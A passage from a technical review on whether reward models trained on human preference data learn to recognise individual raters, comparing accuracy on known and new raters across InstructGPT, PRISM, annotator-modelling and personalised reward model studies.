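The result therefore shows that the models' performance was sensitive to a recruitment group, and not that they learned to identify individual raters.

#### Separating the pair from the person

Holding out people rather than pairs has a drawback for this question. When a pair is in the training data, so are all the same person's other pairs, so the measure combines two effects:

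memorisation = (pair included − only this pair excluded) + (only this pair excluded − whole person excluded).

Each term is the average probability of the observed choice under that condition. Suppose the probability is 0.90 with the pair in training, 0.65 with only that pair removed, and 0.60 with the whole person removed. Memorisation is then 0.30, but only 0.05 of it comes from training on the rater's other choices. The study trained no models with only the pair removed. However, it reports that memorisation varied much more among one person's pairs than between people, which suggests that individual pairs matter more than raters.

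The estimates are also noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs. If the predicted probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the average of five would have a standard error of 0.09. The Shapley values describe associations found by a second network and do not show what the reward models compute or what would happen if a feature changed.

To check the effect of scale, the researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer runs. Memorisation was slightly higher but strongly correlated with the first results, and the same groups of features ranked highest. They draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

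### Accuracy on new raters

If reward models relied heavily on information about particular raters, they should be less accurate with new ones. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the remaining group, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training data. If the 72.4% includes comparisons that the models had trained on, memorisation accounts for some of the gap, and the drop caused by new raters was less than 2.8 points.

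OpenAI hired a separate set of labellers who produced no training data and did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original labellers did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6%.

This is good early evidence against a large effect, but the conditions made one less likely. Most of the prompts came from customers, so their text gave little indication of which labeller would judge them. The company had only about 40 labellers, chosen partly by how they performed on a test, and it recruited the new ones through the same vendors. A chatbot's users would differ from the original labellers much more than the new ones did.

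*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a broader comparison for people who label texts they did not write. The researchers trained BERT on the text alone and on the text with a learned vector for each annotator. They tested both versions on annotators from the training data and on new ones, who have no trained vector. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Task | Text only, known annotators | Text only, new annotators | With identity, known annotators | With identity, new annotators |
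|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 73.9 |
| Emotion | 63.0 | 62.9 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Funnier of two texts | 54.3 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.5 |
| Inference | 40.8 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 40.8 |

On four of the five tasks, the text-only model did almost as well on new annotators as on known ones. One of these tasks, choosing the funnier of two texts, has the same form as a preference comparison. On the fifth task, sentiment, accuracy fell by about 3 points, but part of the fall may come from having less training data. The split with known annotators had 59,000 labels for training and only 1,400 for testing, while the other split held out 30% of the annotators.

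Adding annotator identity improved predictions for known annotators on every task, by 13 points for sentiment, and made predictions for new annotators slightly worse than those from text alone. So a model that relies on identity can do worse on new annotators. But these models were given the annotators' identities, and the text-only results give little evidence that a model without this information infers it when annotators label other people's texts.

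How a developer supplies the rater's identity also matters. When Deng and colleagues put an identifier in front of the text, as Geva and colleagues had done, accuracy on hate speech fell from 75.1% to 64.8%. So if adding an identifier does not improve accuracy, that is weak evidence that identity is irrelevant.

#### Personalised reward models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 hold out some of the people in PRISM, mostly to test reward models that adapt to each user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) divides 723 PRISM users into 280 for training, 65 for validation and 378 for testing. *LoRe* (2025) uses 643 people for training and another 643 as unseen users. It reports that VPL, an earlier personalised method, predicted the preferences of known users well and those of unseen users significantly worse, and it attributes the gap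 to overfitting.

VPL's drop shows what can happen when a method models each person from about four examples. An ordinary reward model doesn't model individuals, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. Many of these tests also give the model some of a new user's choices before testing it. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for instance, each unseen user in a dataset of Reddit summaries supplies 50 labelled pairs. Such a test measures how quickly a model adapts to someone, whereas a strict held-out-rater test would give it no data from that person.

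*P-GenRM* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters reached 63.3% and 63.4% accuracy on a personalised version of PRISM. On a similar version of Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 67.2% with the smaller model to 71.1% with the larger one. Using a larger model evidently did not help with whatever makes PRISM's choices hard to predict. But a low score could reflect disagreement, noise or reliance on known raters, and only a random split of equal size would show how much is due to reliance on known raters.

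### When new raters have different tastes

Accuracy can also drop on new raters simply because their preferences differ. Suppose half of all people always prefer the longer answer and half the shorter one, and a company recruits 32 raters at random. One preference will usually have a majority in the pool by chance, and that majority averages 57%. A reward model that learns the majority's preference is then right an average of 57% of the time for these raters and 50% for new ones. This 7-point gap arises even if the model cannot tell raters apart. With 1,500 raters, it would be about 1 point.

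InstructGPT's reward models were each trained on ratings from about 32 labellers, and their gap was 2.8 points. Most choices between answers are less divisive than this example, but chance differences in taste could plausibly explain much of the gap.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives a general result about the number of raters. It considers m raters, drawn at random from the population of users, who each judge n examples. It then bounds how much worse a trained model can do on the whole population than the best model of its kind. For large m, the main part of the bound is proportional to

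√((W/n + B) / m),

where W is the average variance of the model's loss within one rater's judgements and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. More judgements per rater reduce only the term with W. To reduce the effect of B, which comes from differences between people, a developer needs more raters. If W is 0.2 and B is 0.02, for example, 400 raters who judge 100 examples each give a bound about three times smaller than 40 raters who judge 1,000 each, for the same total of 40,000 judgements.

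The paper also tested its approach on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as length. An ordinary reward model became less accurate on 500 new users as tastes became more mixed. When users are equally likely to like or dislike each feature, every user has an equally common opposite who makes the reverse choice on every pair, so no single ranking can average better than 50% accuracy. The simulated users wrote no prompts and the text contained no trace of them, so the model's difficulty with new users came from those users' tastes.

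Differences in taste can harm what the model learns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious cues such as text format. The conflict may push a model towards superficial features even if it never learns who holds which view.

The memorisation study also found signs of raters' personal taste. In PRISM, the pairs that the reward models predicted moderately well, whether or not those pairs were in their training data, often involved opinionated answers on political subjects. People with different views would choose differently between such answers, so the text alone isn't enough to predict which one a given person will prefer.

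A developer could use Community Alignment to test whether a reward model performs better on known raters than on new ones because it recognises them or because the groups' tastes differ by chance. Many people judged the same shared prompts, so the text of these prompts does not identify the rater. The developer would measure the performance gap between known and new raters on these prompts and on prompts that people wrote themselves, using random splits of equal size in both cases. Chance differences in taste would produce a gap on both kinds of prompt. A larger gap on self-written prompts would suggest that the model recognises its raters, or that new people raise unfamiliar subjects. Having new raters judge the known raters' prompts would help to distinguish these explanations, because the subjects would be familiar.
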